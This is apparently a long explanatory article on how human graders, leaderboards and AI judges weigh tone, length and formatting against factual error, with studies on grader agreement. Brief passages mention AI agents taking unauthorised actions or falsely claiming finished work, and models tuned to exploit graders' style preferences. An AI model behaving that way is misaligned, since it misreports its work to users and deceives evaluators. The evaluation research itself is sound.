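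The 12 participants in one study failed to recognise incorrect ChatGPT answers 39 percent of the time. In interviews afterwards, seven attributed this to ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The study found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but with so few participants, it could easily have failed to detect such a link.

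The programmers rated the human answers as more correct on average and preferred them 65 percent of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 percent of the time. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so if the participants had reached every question equally often and ignored correctness, about 63 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. Ten of the 12 participants named correctness as a reason for their preferences, but considering it doesn't seem to have helped much when they chose ChatGPT's answer.

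People don't always know what has swayed them, so an experiment that changes the wording is better evidence than an interview. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used hidden instructions to make several models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

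| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in more assertive answers, but the crowdworkers reported fewer. For cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate, but for assertive answers, they did so at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

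This is strong evidence that crowdworkers miss many errors, and somewhat weaker evidence that tone is the reason. The instructions that changed the tone also tended to make cautious answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would keep every claim the same and only add or remove phrases such as "I think". The researchers also knew what they were testing when they checked for errors themselves. Everyone marked errors only as present or absent, so the crowdworkers may have missed mostly trivial ones.

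Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect too. When they paired some answers with the wrong question, crowdworkers rightly called the answers irrelevant, but they also became more likely to call them factually wrong, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the question. When people checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely than scores from people who gave only an overall rating. Asking graders to look for errors first is therefore an easy improvement, although it can't help with errors they don't find.

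These three studies of chatbots tested models from 2023 or earlier, mostly with people who had little time or reason to check. Experts grading newer models have done better in some respects, but they can still give style, tone and length too much weight. The physicians who rated AI-written discharge summaries about as highly as doctors' had themselves recorded the AI's extra errors. If they were too generous to the AI, they gave those errors too little weight rather than overlooking them.

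### Taking style out of a leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena (now Arena), people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking that AI companies follow closely. In August 2024 its organisers introduced "style control", which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method.

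The ordinary ranking gives every model a strength, β, and estimates the probability that model A beats model B as

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Style control adds a term for each of four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their total and then rescaled. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The program estimates all the βs and γs together from the votes. The γs account for the wins associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers, and the new ranking uses only the βs.

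Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, one unit on the rescaled length measure raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. One unit of any of the formatting features adds less than a percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, from 0.031 to 0.111. Graders may therefore seem to prefer lists partly because they prefer long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

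| Model | Overall rank before | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

With style control, three models that had tied for sixth place ended up as much as 14 places apart. This change isn't necessarily all a correction for voters' bias. If a model writes long answers because it shows its working, and people vote for it because the working is right, the calculation may treat part of that advantage as style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem with a similar example. Style control also doesn't check facts, so a confident falsehood can still beat a correct answer of the same length.

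In 2025 the organisers added emojis and tone to the calculation, using an AI model to sort answers into five tones. According to Arena, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, but very negative answers, which include sarcastic ones, also beat them 54 percent of the time. Arena says this is probably because some people had asked the model to make fun of them. Sarcasm is a flaw only if the user didn't want it, so a grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether to count it as one.

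Developers may also tune their models to win votes. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that language models can climb rankings such as this one by exploiting preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis. Other leaderboards now make similar adjustments. The one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

Style control still appears to be Arena's default for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena went back to ranking models that search the web without style control, because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the norm elsewhere. Gemini 3.5 Flash joined the ranking in May 2026, and when a user pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing from the public table of adjusted scores, someone at Arena updated the table.

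In May 2026 Arena also began correcting for two more biases in votes from some of its conversations, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In June it launched a ranking of AI agents based on signs of success or trouble, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to ask again. In October it added an "Alignment Index" of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. The index addresses a gap in style control, because a user may happily vote for an agent that only pretended to do the work.

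### When style deserves the marks

Readers have good reasons to care how an answer is written. They are more likely to follow clear instructions correctly, and a longer answer may contain something they need. Courtesy can matter too, because a beginner who stops asking questions after a rude reply may leave a bug in place. Kabir and colleagues cite research showing that arrogant and rude comments discourage beginners from asking questions on Stack Overflow.

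Good writing can also be a reasonable clue to good content. Rezaei and Lovorn point out that students who write well usually know more, and that they deliberately reversed this relationship in their experiment. A busy marker who relies on the writing will therefore be right more often than the experiment suggests. The clue is less useful for language models, which can write fluently about things they have got wrong. In Hosking and colleagues' study, assertiveness was misleading because the assertive answers contained the most factual errors.

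Researchers can tell a fair preference from a bias by giving graders two versions of an answer that make exactly the same claims in different styles. If graders prefer the polite version overall, they may simply value politeness. If they also rate it as more accurate, that rating is biased, because the facts are the same. The points that markers gave for missing citations are also convincing evidence of bias, because valuing good prose could not justify them.

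Researchers could also let graders choose between answers, point out the factual error, and ask them to choose again. Graders who change their minds had missed the error or its importance, while those who stick with the wrong answer are knowingly choosing style over accuracy. Researchers can then ask whether that choice serves the person who would use the answer. Kabir and colleagues' interviews would have been a good place to try this.

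Neither method shows whether style helps the reader, which researchers can test only by having people use the answers. Suppose they give half of a group a curt explanation of how to renew a passport and the other half a friendly one with the same steps. If more people in the friendly group send off the right form, graders were right to reward the tone. If both groups do equally well, graders can still prefer the friendly version, but that preference shouldn't outweigh a wrong fee or a missing document.

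LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial could, for example, remove the headings and bold text from a random half of answers to measure how much formatting affects votes. But people vote for the answer they like without reporting what happened when they used it, so the trial wouldn't show whether formatting made the answers more useful.

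## Do AI judges punish tone and formatting more than error?

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that one AI judge took far more off a model's score for sarcasm than for false statements, even though AI judges may have advantages over human graders in catching errors. Crowdworkers who grade chatbot answers miss many false statements, partly because they have little time to check them. An AI judge reads every answer to the end and may know more about the subject.

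The study used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on a wide range of subjects. For each question, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 and rates which is better on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the two answers. The model's final score is its win rate against GPT-4.

Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of their best-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Llama 3 8B, in four ways. They changed one salient fact in each answer, for instance by turning a claim that something always holds into a claim that it never does. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the other three changes and was told not to alter or remove any factual claim.

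| Version | Change to each answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| Wrong | One salient fact altered | 13% |
| Concise | Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | An obnoxious and irritating tone throughout | 96% |

If the original answers had won 40 percent of their comparisons, the wrong ones would still have won about 35 percent, and the sarcastic ones less than 2 percent.

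Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate answers overall and on five criteria. Across the models they compared, style ratings correlated almost perfectly with overall scores, averaging 0.999 over four judges. The average correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

A developer who relies on such a judge can be misled about what training has achieved. After one model in the study was trained further on preferences between answers, its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety results improved, but the judge's score did not show that the model now got more facts wrong.

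### What the four percentages measure

Sarcasm reduced this model's wins far more than false facts did, but the judge may not have considered sarcasm the worse fault. A win rate mainly measures how often one answer beats another, not by how much. If two answers are about equally good and one is sarcastic, a sensible judge will pick the polite one, even if the sarcasm hardly matters. A small fault can therefore remove nearly all of a model's wins if it decides every close comparison.

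The changes also differed in size. The team made the whole answer sarcastic in one version but changed only one fact in the other. It would be fairer to compare one sarcastic remark with one factual error, or a wholly sarcastic answer with a wholly false one.

We also can't tell from the 13 percent whether the judge missed the errors or considered them minor. If the original answers had won 100 comparisons, they would lose 13 of those wins if the judge noticed only 13 errors and treated each as fatal, or if it noticed all 100 and thought most were too small to change the result. The judge probably did miss some errors, because Feuer and colleagues saved money on this test by using GPT-4o-mini instead of the larger model that normally judges the benchmark. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 penalised major factual errors almost as heavily as bad grammar.

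Rewriting as such doesn't explain the loss for sarcasm. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the bland answers too, and those lost only 8 percent.

The near-perfect correlation for style is weaker evidence than it looks. The models in the study ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and stronger models usually write better and get more right. The judge also gave all its ratings in the same response, so a halo effect could have made them more similar. A separate judge call for each criterion would reduce that risk.

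Feuer and colleagues advise against assuming that every benchmark with an AI judge has the same bias. They tested one small judge on one model's answers to one set of questions. That judge let most of the planted errors pass but marked down answers with an unpleasant tone nearly every time, which is reason enough to test other judges.

### Newer judges and planted errors

Some newer judges penalise factual errors heavily. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with good answers to 50 questions and had GPT-4o alter each of them in eleven ways. It added factual errors to one version, padding to another and false or irrelevant citations to a third. Judges then used a detailed rubric to score each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

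| Judge | Original answers | Answers with factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.20 | 3.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 3.22 |

Factual errors lowered these judges' scores by 56 to 64 percent. Padding lowered GPT-4o's average only from 9.12 to 8.78, while a bad citation lowered it to 3.94. The rubric emphasised correctness and relevance, and the judges scored each answer separately, so a slightly more pleasant answer couldn't win outright. Either difference could help explain why the result differs so much from the 2024 one.

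Gao and colleagues report keeping only the altered answers that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had already scored at 9 or more. Yet GPT-4o later gave the ones with factual errors an average of 4.00, and the paper doesn't explain the change. If the filter worked as described, GPT-4o had already overlooked the surviving errors once, which makes its later penalties more impressive. It would also mean that the same judge can give the same answer a 9 or a 4, perhaps depending on its instructions.

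The eleven changes included an emotional tone but not sarcasm or rudeness, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a judge that takes six points off for an error would take as many off for an insult.

### A preference for markdown

A judge can be strict about errors and still favor formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. For 30 of the pairs, two people also chose the answer they would rather read and use.

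| Reader or judge | Chose markdown | Gap from the human average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 57% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −3 |

The human average comes from just two readers, Soumik and a volunteer, who agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Soumik left out a third reader, who had picked the first answer every time. The margin of error is about 13 points, so people's true preference for markdown could be as high as 70 percent. Llama's 73 percent would then be unremarkable, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 percent would still be far too high.

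The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and reasoning questions, where headings and lists may well help. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. So the judges may partly be rewarding formatting that helps the reader, even if they reward it too much.

Because the two answers had the same content, the experiment shows how judges choose when content is equal, but not whether they would prefer an answer with an error because it used a bulleted list. Soumik's results on another benchmark, LLMBar, address that question more directly. Each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer and one that is worse but superficially appealing.

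| Judge | Markdown preference (−1 to 1) | Right choice on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 73.4% |

The preference score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, over all 50 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred markdown most strongly but also made the fewest errors, while GPT-4o had almost no preference and was wrong about a quarter of the time. LLMBar's worse answers may appeal to judges for reasons other than formatting, so the two columns measure somewhat different things. Still, a judge that prefers markdown can evidently recognise the better answer in most cases. When Soumik told Claude to reason step by step before judging, it chose correctly 87 percent of the time, and its preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

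Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama tended to prefer an answer padded with extra words but no new facts, while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter version. But when a cut removed real content, all five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88 percent of cases. Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the percentages may not hold for the judges people use now.

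### Stress tests

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a tool that alters answers to check whether a judge's grades change when and only when they should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average share of grades that matched the expected grade. The formatting changes were blank lines, extra spaces and indentation.

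| Change to the answer | School essays, graded 1 to 6 | HarmBench (harmful content) | FORTRESS (security risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same answer again | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Formatting only | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

The top row of the table gives reason to doubt Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes affect judges more than wording changes do. On the essays, the judges matched the expected grade only 38 percent of the time even when nothing had changed, so formatting can't explain those mismatches. On HarmBench, formatting does seem to have made the judges somewhat less accurate. On FORTRESS it had little effect, but the judges gave the wrong verdict on half the answers that deserved the opposite one. That is closer to missing a serious error than to overreacting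 to a trivial flaw.

All these percentages are rough, because Dev and colleagues used only 10 to 16 samples from each benchmark. Matching a grade exactly is also a hard standard for essays. When the tool generated essays meant to deserve a particular grade, the judges missed that grade by an average of only 0.23 to 0.48 points on the six-point scale.

The judges did best on records of what AI agents had done. Dev and colleagues edited 16 of these records to violate the rubric. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11. Among another 16 records, edited to meet the rubric, Gemini wrongly flagged four and the other judges flagged one each. Most of the judges could therefore find a serious failure in a long record without flagging every record.

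KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, tested a much weaker judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B that runs on a personal computer. KC took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them by cutting or shuffling sentences, corrupting numbers, removing names or adding repeated sentences. The judge then chose between the good answer and the damaged one twice, once in each order.

| Language | Chose the good answer | Chose the padded answer, when padding was the damage | Same choice in both orders |
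|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 7.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 25% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 17.5% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 17.5% | 48% |

Padding rarely fooled this judge in English, but its choice often depended on which answer came first. If it never declared a tie, the figures imply that in English and Hindi it was right every time it made the same choice in both orders. Asking twice and sending the disagreements to a person would then have caught all its mistakes in those two languages, but the person would have had to read about a third of the pairs. In Swahili, 8 of the 48 consistent choices would still have been wrong. KC didn't change the tone of any answer, so the test doesn't show whether this judge would punish rudeness more than a corrupted number.

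### Which factual error is worse?

An AI judge that notices an error can still misjudge how much it matters. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of 25 university students with those of GPT-4o, Doubao and two DeepSeek models. The researchers wrote Chinese descriptions of photographs, then changed a single character in each to introduce an error. For example, a man in a yellow top playing tennis became a woman, a boy, a man in a purple top or a man in a yellow overcoat.

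The students and models scored the quality of each faulty description from 0 to 100, sometimes comparing it with the photograph and sometimes with a correct description. The table shows the scores from comparisons with a correct description, as points above or below the score for a wrong age. Lower numbers mean the rater treated the error as more serious.

| Rater | Wrong gender | Wrong colour | Wrong garment |
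|---|---|---|---|
| Students | −25.3 | −12.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-4o | −7.9 | +1.3 | +9.0 |
| Doubao | −22.1 | −4.2 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −15.6 | +1.0 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13.3 | +4.4 | +10.8 |

The students and the models all rated a wrong gender as the worst error and a wrong garment as the mildest. The students rated a wrong colour as clearly worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models rated the two about equally. Doubao also rated colour as worse than age, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

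The models' scores correlated with the students' at between 0.72 and 0.78, but GPT-4o was far more lenient. The study estimated that when GPT-4o compared a description with a correct one, it gave a wrong colour about 79 out of 100 on average, while the students gave it 38. A pass mark of 60 would have let through an error that the students thought serious.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender from text but lack the human brain's special processing of colour. Their experiment didn't test this explanation. In an earlier study they cite, people ranked colour worst and age mildest, so there may be no single human ranking for a model to match.

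The ratings also measured the quality of a description, not the harm its errors could cause. A wrong colour is harmless in a caption for a tennis photograph, but in a police appeal for a missing child it could send people looking for the wrong child. Neither the students nor the models knew who would use the description. All the planted errors were factual, so the study can't show how a judge would weigh a factual error against a rude tone.

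### Errors that the answer doesn't reveal

Judges can see tone and formatting by reading an answer, but they often need to look elsewhere for evidence that it is wrong. In one case, someone asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

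Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave that reply to an AI judge three times without the passages, and the judge found nothing wrong. When the judge was given the passages, it flagged the error and cited the range. A judge grading on tone would have liked the reply, which was fluent and careful and seemed honest about what the model didn't know.

Kumar and colleagues then gave three judges 1,100 claims to check, with and without the documents meant to support them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good ones it leaves alone. Guessing would score 50 percent. The three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 57 and 59 percent without the documents and between 78 and 80 percent with them. Having the documents made a much larger difference than the choice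 of judge, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether the source helped depended on where the evidence of the error was. Across 49 types of error, the source raised the detection rate by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the answer. It lowered the rate by 10 points when the answer contained all the evidence, as with a grammatical mistake.

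When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences from news summaries without seeing the source article, it flagged 93 percent of the wrong sentences, but also 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31 percent of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the errors. Without the article, it couldn't tell correct sentences from wrong ones, and it flagged nearly everything because its instructions were to look for errors.

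If a judge that only has to pick the better of two answers can't tell which is true, it may choose by what it can compare, such as politeness and layout. This would explain why an AI judge can punish tone more than error without rating tone as more important. But this explanation is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues didn't vary the tone of any answer.

Missing evidence probably explains less of the 2024 result, because the judge saw the same question as the model and first wrote its own answer, which it could compare with a false "never". It more likely missed errors because its knowledge or attention was limited.

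### What supplying the source can and can't do

A judge given the source still has to find the relevant part of it. On summaries of long documents, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9 to 70.0 percent. Extracts may be more practical. In a test on 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text. The judge found 91 percent of the errors, compared with 93 percent when it had the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer.

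Many testers already have a reference answer, a good response written in advance, but giving it to the judge along with the source can make the judge worse. For news summaries, the reference undid most of the benefit of having the article, and the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged rose from 31 to 70 percent. Two good summaries may include different facts, and the judge tended to treat anything missing from the reference as an error. A reference helped when each question had a single correct answer, raising balanced accuracy from 85 percent with the source alone to about 90 percent with both.

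A source text in another language can also distract the judge. For translations out of English, showing the judge the original text reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

Some of the figures depend on how Kumar and colleagues decided whether a judge had found an error. In one set of 400 answers, a language model checked whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. Measured this way, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65 to 91 percent. When any complaint that quoted the faulty text counted, the judge found 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it. The results for the 1,100 claims avoid this problem because the judge only had to say whether each claim had support. Kumar and colleagues also wrote down detailed predictions before most of their runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard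 they had set.

Missing evidence can do more damage when a model acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues had two models revise 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program then counted how many requirements the revised responses met.

| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
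| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |

After feedback from the judge that saw only the response, the models met 90 requirements they had missed but broke 331 they had already met. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points when Kumar and colleagues also showed the judge the user's request with the requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt. That setup is closer to a real product, where a judge would normally see at least the request.

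## How far do graders disagree about severity, and why?

Most of the studies so far check a grader against labels that other people supplied, and those people don't always agree with each other. Pairs of GDPval experts agreed 71 percent of the time, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written code that their projects had accepted years earlier. How good these figures are depends on how often graders would agree by chance. When a label such as "critical" is rare, graders can agree more than 90 percent of the time by chance alone.

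### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders read the same 100 outputs and each marks five as critical, with no overlap. They agree on 90 percent of the outputs because both left those unmarked, but they don't agree on any critical failure.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

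If each grader picked five of the 100 outputs at random, they would agree on a given output with probability 0.905, the sum of 0.05 × 0.05 (both mark it) and 0.95 × 0.95 (neither does). Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. That is slightly worse than picking at random. Perfect agreement scores 1. If the graders had shared four of their five critical outputs, raw agreement would have risen only from 90 to 98 percent, but kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.79. By the same formula, GDPval's 71 percent agreement, with 50 percent expected by chance, gives a kappa of about 0.42.

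In its basic form, kappa compares two graders and treats every mismatch alike. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, even if each has rated only some of the outputs, and it can penalise a large gap more than a small one:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. One common version squares the difference between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention that an alpha of 0.80 or more is good and that data with an alpha below 0.67 can't support firm conclusions.

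### When most outputs are harmless

Because alpha divides by *D*ₑ, it depends on the outputs as well as the graders. If nearly every output is harmless, ratings drawn at random will rarely differ, so *D*ₑ is low and a few small disagreements can push alpha towards zero.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports 82,256 ratings of how harmful eight models' answers were. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw harmful answers, and annotators rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table shows four of the models.

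| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The annotators gave identical ratings least often for Pixtral's answers, yet Pixtral's alpha is nearly twice Claude's. Pixtral's answers ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, so the annotators' disagreements were small compared with the differences between answers. Claude's answers varied much less. GPT-4o had as many harmless ratings as Claude, but 5 percent of its ratings were "extremely harmful", against 1.5 percent of Claude's.

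The last column is Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and works better when most ratings fall on the same level. Claude ranks first on this measure and Pixtral last. Reporting only one of these statistics can make the same ratings look excellent or useless, so it helps to also show how often the annotators used each level.

When the annotators disagreed, they mostly differed by one step, usually between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. One annotator almost never called an answer harmless when another called it extremely harmful. This is reassuring, but the prompts were requests for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, where harm may be easier to recognise than in subtly wrong advice.

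Van Doren and Ford's earlier paper on the first four models, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), reported an overall alpha of about 0.80 and attributed lower agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to its frequent refusals. The later figures make that explanation doubtful, because GPT-4o has the highest alpha of all eight models even though refusals account for 63 percent of its ratings, compared with only 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.5's.

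### Missed, or rated lower?

Suppose a chatbot tells someone it's fine to drive after taking an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. One grader calls the answer critical and another gives it a much lower label. The second grader may not know that the drug causes drowsiness, and so may see no error. They may know, but think the drowsiness is usually too slight to matter. Or they may expect the same harm as the first grader, but keep "critical" for errors that will probably kill someone. The labels alone don't show whether the second grader missed the failure, expected less harm or set a higher threshold for "critical".

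Translation research can separate the first of these from the other two, because graders mark the faulty words as well as rating how severe each error is. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations and rated each error from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical), with 4 and 5 counted as major. Three linguists worked independently on each translation, and two of them served as the reference. The table shows how the third linguist or an AI judge treated every 100 major errors in the reference.

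| Grader | Missed | Found, but rated 1 or 2 | Found and rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 35 | 11 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 13 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 | 15 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 11 | 57 |

When one linguist rated an error as major, the other linguists missed it about three times as often as they found it but gave it a low rating of 1 or 2. The AI judges missed fewer of these errors, but underrated at least as many of those they found.

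Popov and colleagues conclude that both experts and AI judges substantially underrate major errors, but their reference is only another expert's opinion. Any linguist will look lenient when compared on the errors a colleague rated highest, and swapping their roles would make the colleague look lenient. Overall, the linguists each used the top two severity levels about equally often, for between 1.0 and 1.1 errors per translation. GPT-5.4 used them more often, for 1.55 errors per translation, yet it still gave a 1 or 2 to 18 percent of the major errors it found. This suggests that it disagreed with the linguists about which errors were serious, rather than being generally too lenient.

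Some of the underrating may not be real, because a grader got credit for finding an error if the words they marked overlapped it by even one character. A grader who marked only a clumsy ending on a mistranslated word would count as having found the mistranslation and underrated it.

Time and training seem to reduce missed errors. The linguists took a median of 14 minutes per translation and found 65 percent of each other's major errors. In-house assessors without translation training took 5 minutes and found 50 to 56 percent. Annotators for a public translation contest, who typically spend little more than a minute and follow different instructions, found 27 percent.

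A second opinion can also help, though mainly with smaller errors. When linguists went back over another 600 translations with an AI judge's report, they marked 26 percent more errors but only 11 percent more major ones. Popov and colleagues didn't check whether the additions were right.

### Same order, different threshold

Two graders can agree on which outputs are worse but label their severity differently, just as two teachers can rank a class identically but set different pass marks. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of harm to disabled people, suggests that this happens. The study collected 175 prompts on subjects such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Four annotators, whose experience of disability included impaired mobility and low vision, rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5. They also rated its severity as mild, moderate or severe in three respects: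 how quickly someone should respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person.

Agreement (alpha) was 0.63 for harmfulness but only 0.43 to 0.56 for the severity questions. The annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Yet their rankings of the twelve categories of harm, which included stereotyping and physical danger, were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99.

A company could therefore use any one of the four annotators' ratings to choose which category to work on first. It couldn't safely adopt a rule such as "investigate everything rated 4 or above", because the amount of work would depend on who did the rating. The correlation may also overstate how much the annotators agreed, because it compares averages over at least ten prompts per category, and they could have ordered individual prompts quite differently. The ratings also cover only the prompts,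 and a mild prompt can still produce a harmful answer.

AI judges also have thresholds, and irrelevant wording in their instructions can shift them. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), Zhang and Li asked eight models to score the relevance of search results from 0 to 3, using instructions that ranged from rude to extremely deferential but kept the same scoring rules. Most judges changed little, but DeepSeek V4 Flash became stricter when the instructions were very rude or very polite.

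DeepSeek had previously scored results 0.54 points higher than people did on average, so becoming stricter brought it closer to the human labels and raised its kappa from 0.43 to 0.48. But tone barely affected the quality of any judge's rankings. Zhang and Li conclude that DeepSeek's threshold had moved, and that the higher kappa didn't show better judgement. The same shift would have looked like a larger improvement against stricter human graders, and might have looked like a mistake against more lenient ones. The study concerned relevance, so it doesn't show whether politeness would change which failures a judge labels critical.

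Where the threshold falls can reverse a comparison between models. Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against its predecessor GPT-4o. Their success rates match the share of ratings at 2 or above, which puts the threshold exactly where the annotators disagreed most. Raising it by one step changes the result:

| Ratings that count as harmful | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
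|---|---|---|
| 2 (mildly harmful) or higher | 19% | 27% |
| 3 (moderately harmful) or higher | 15% | 13% |

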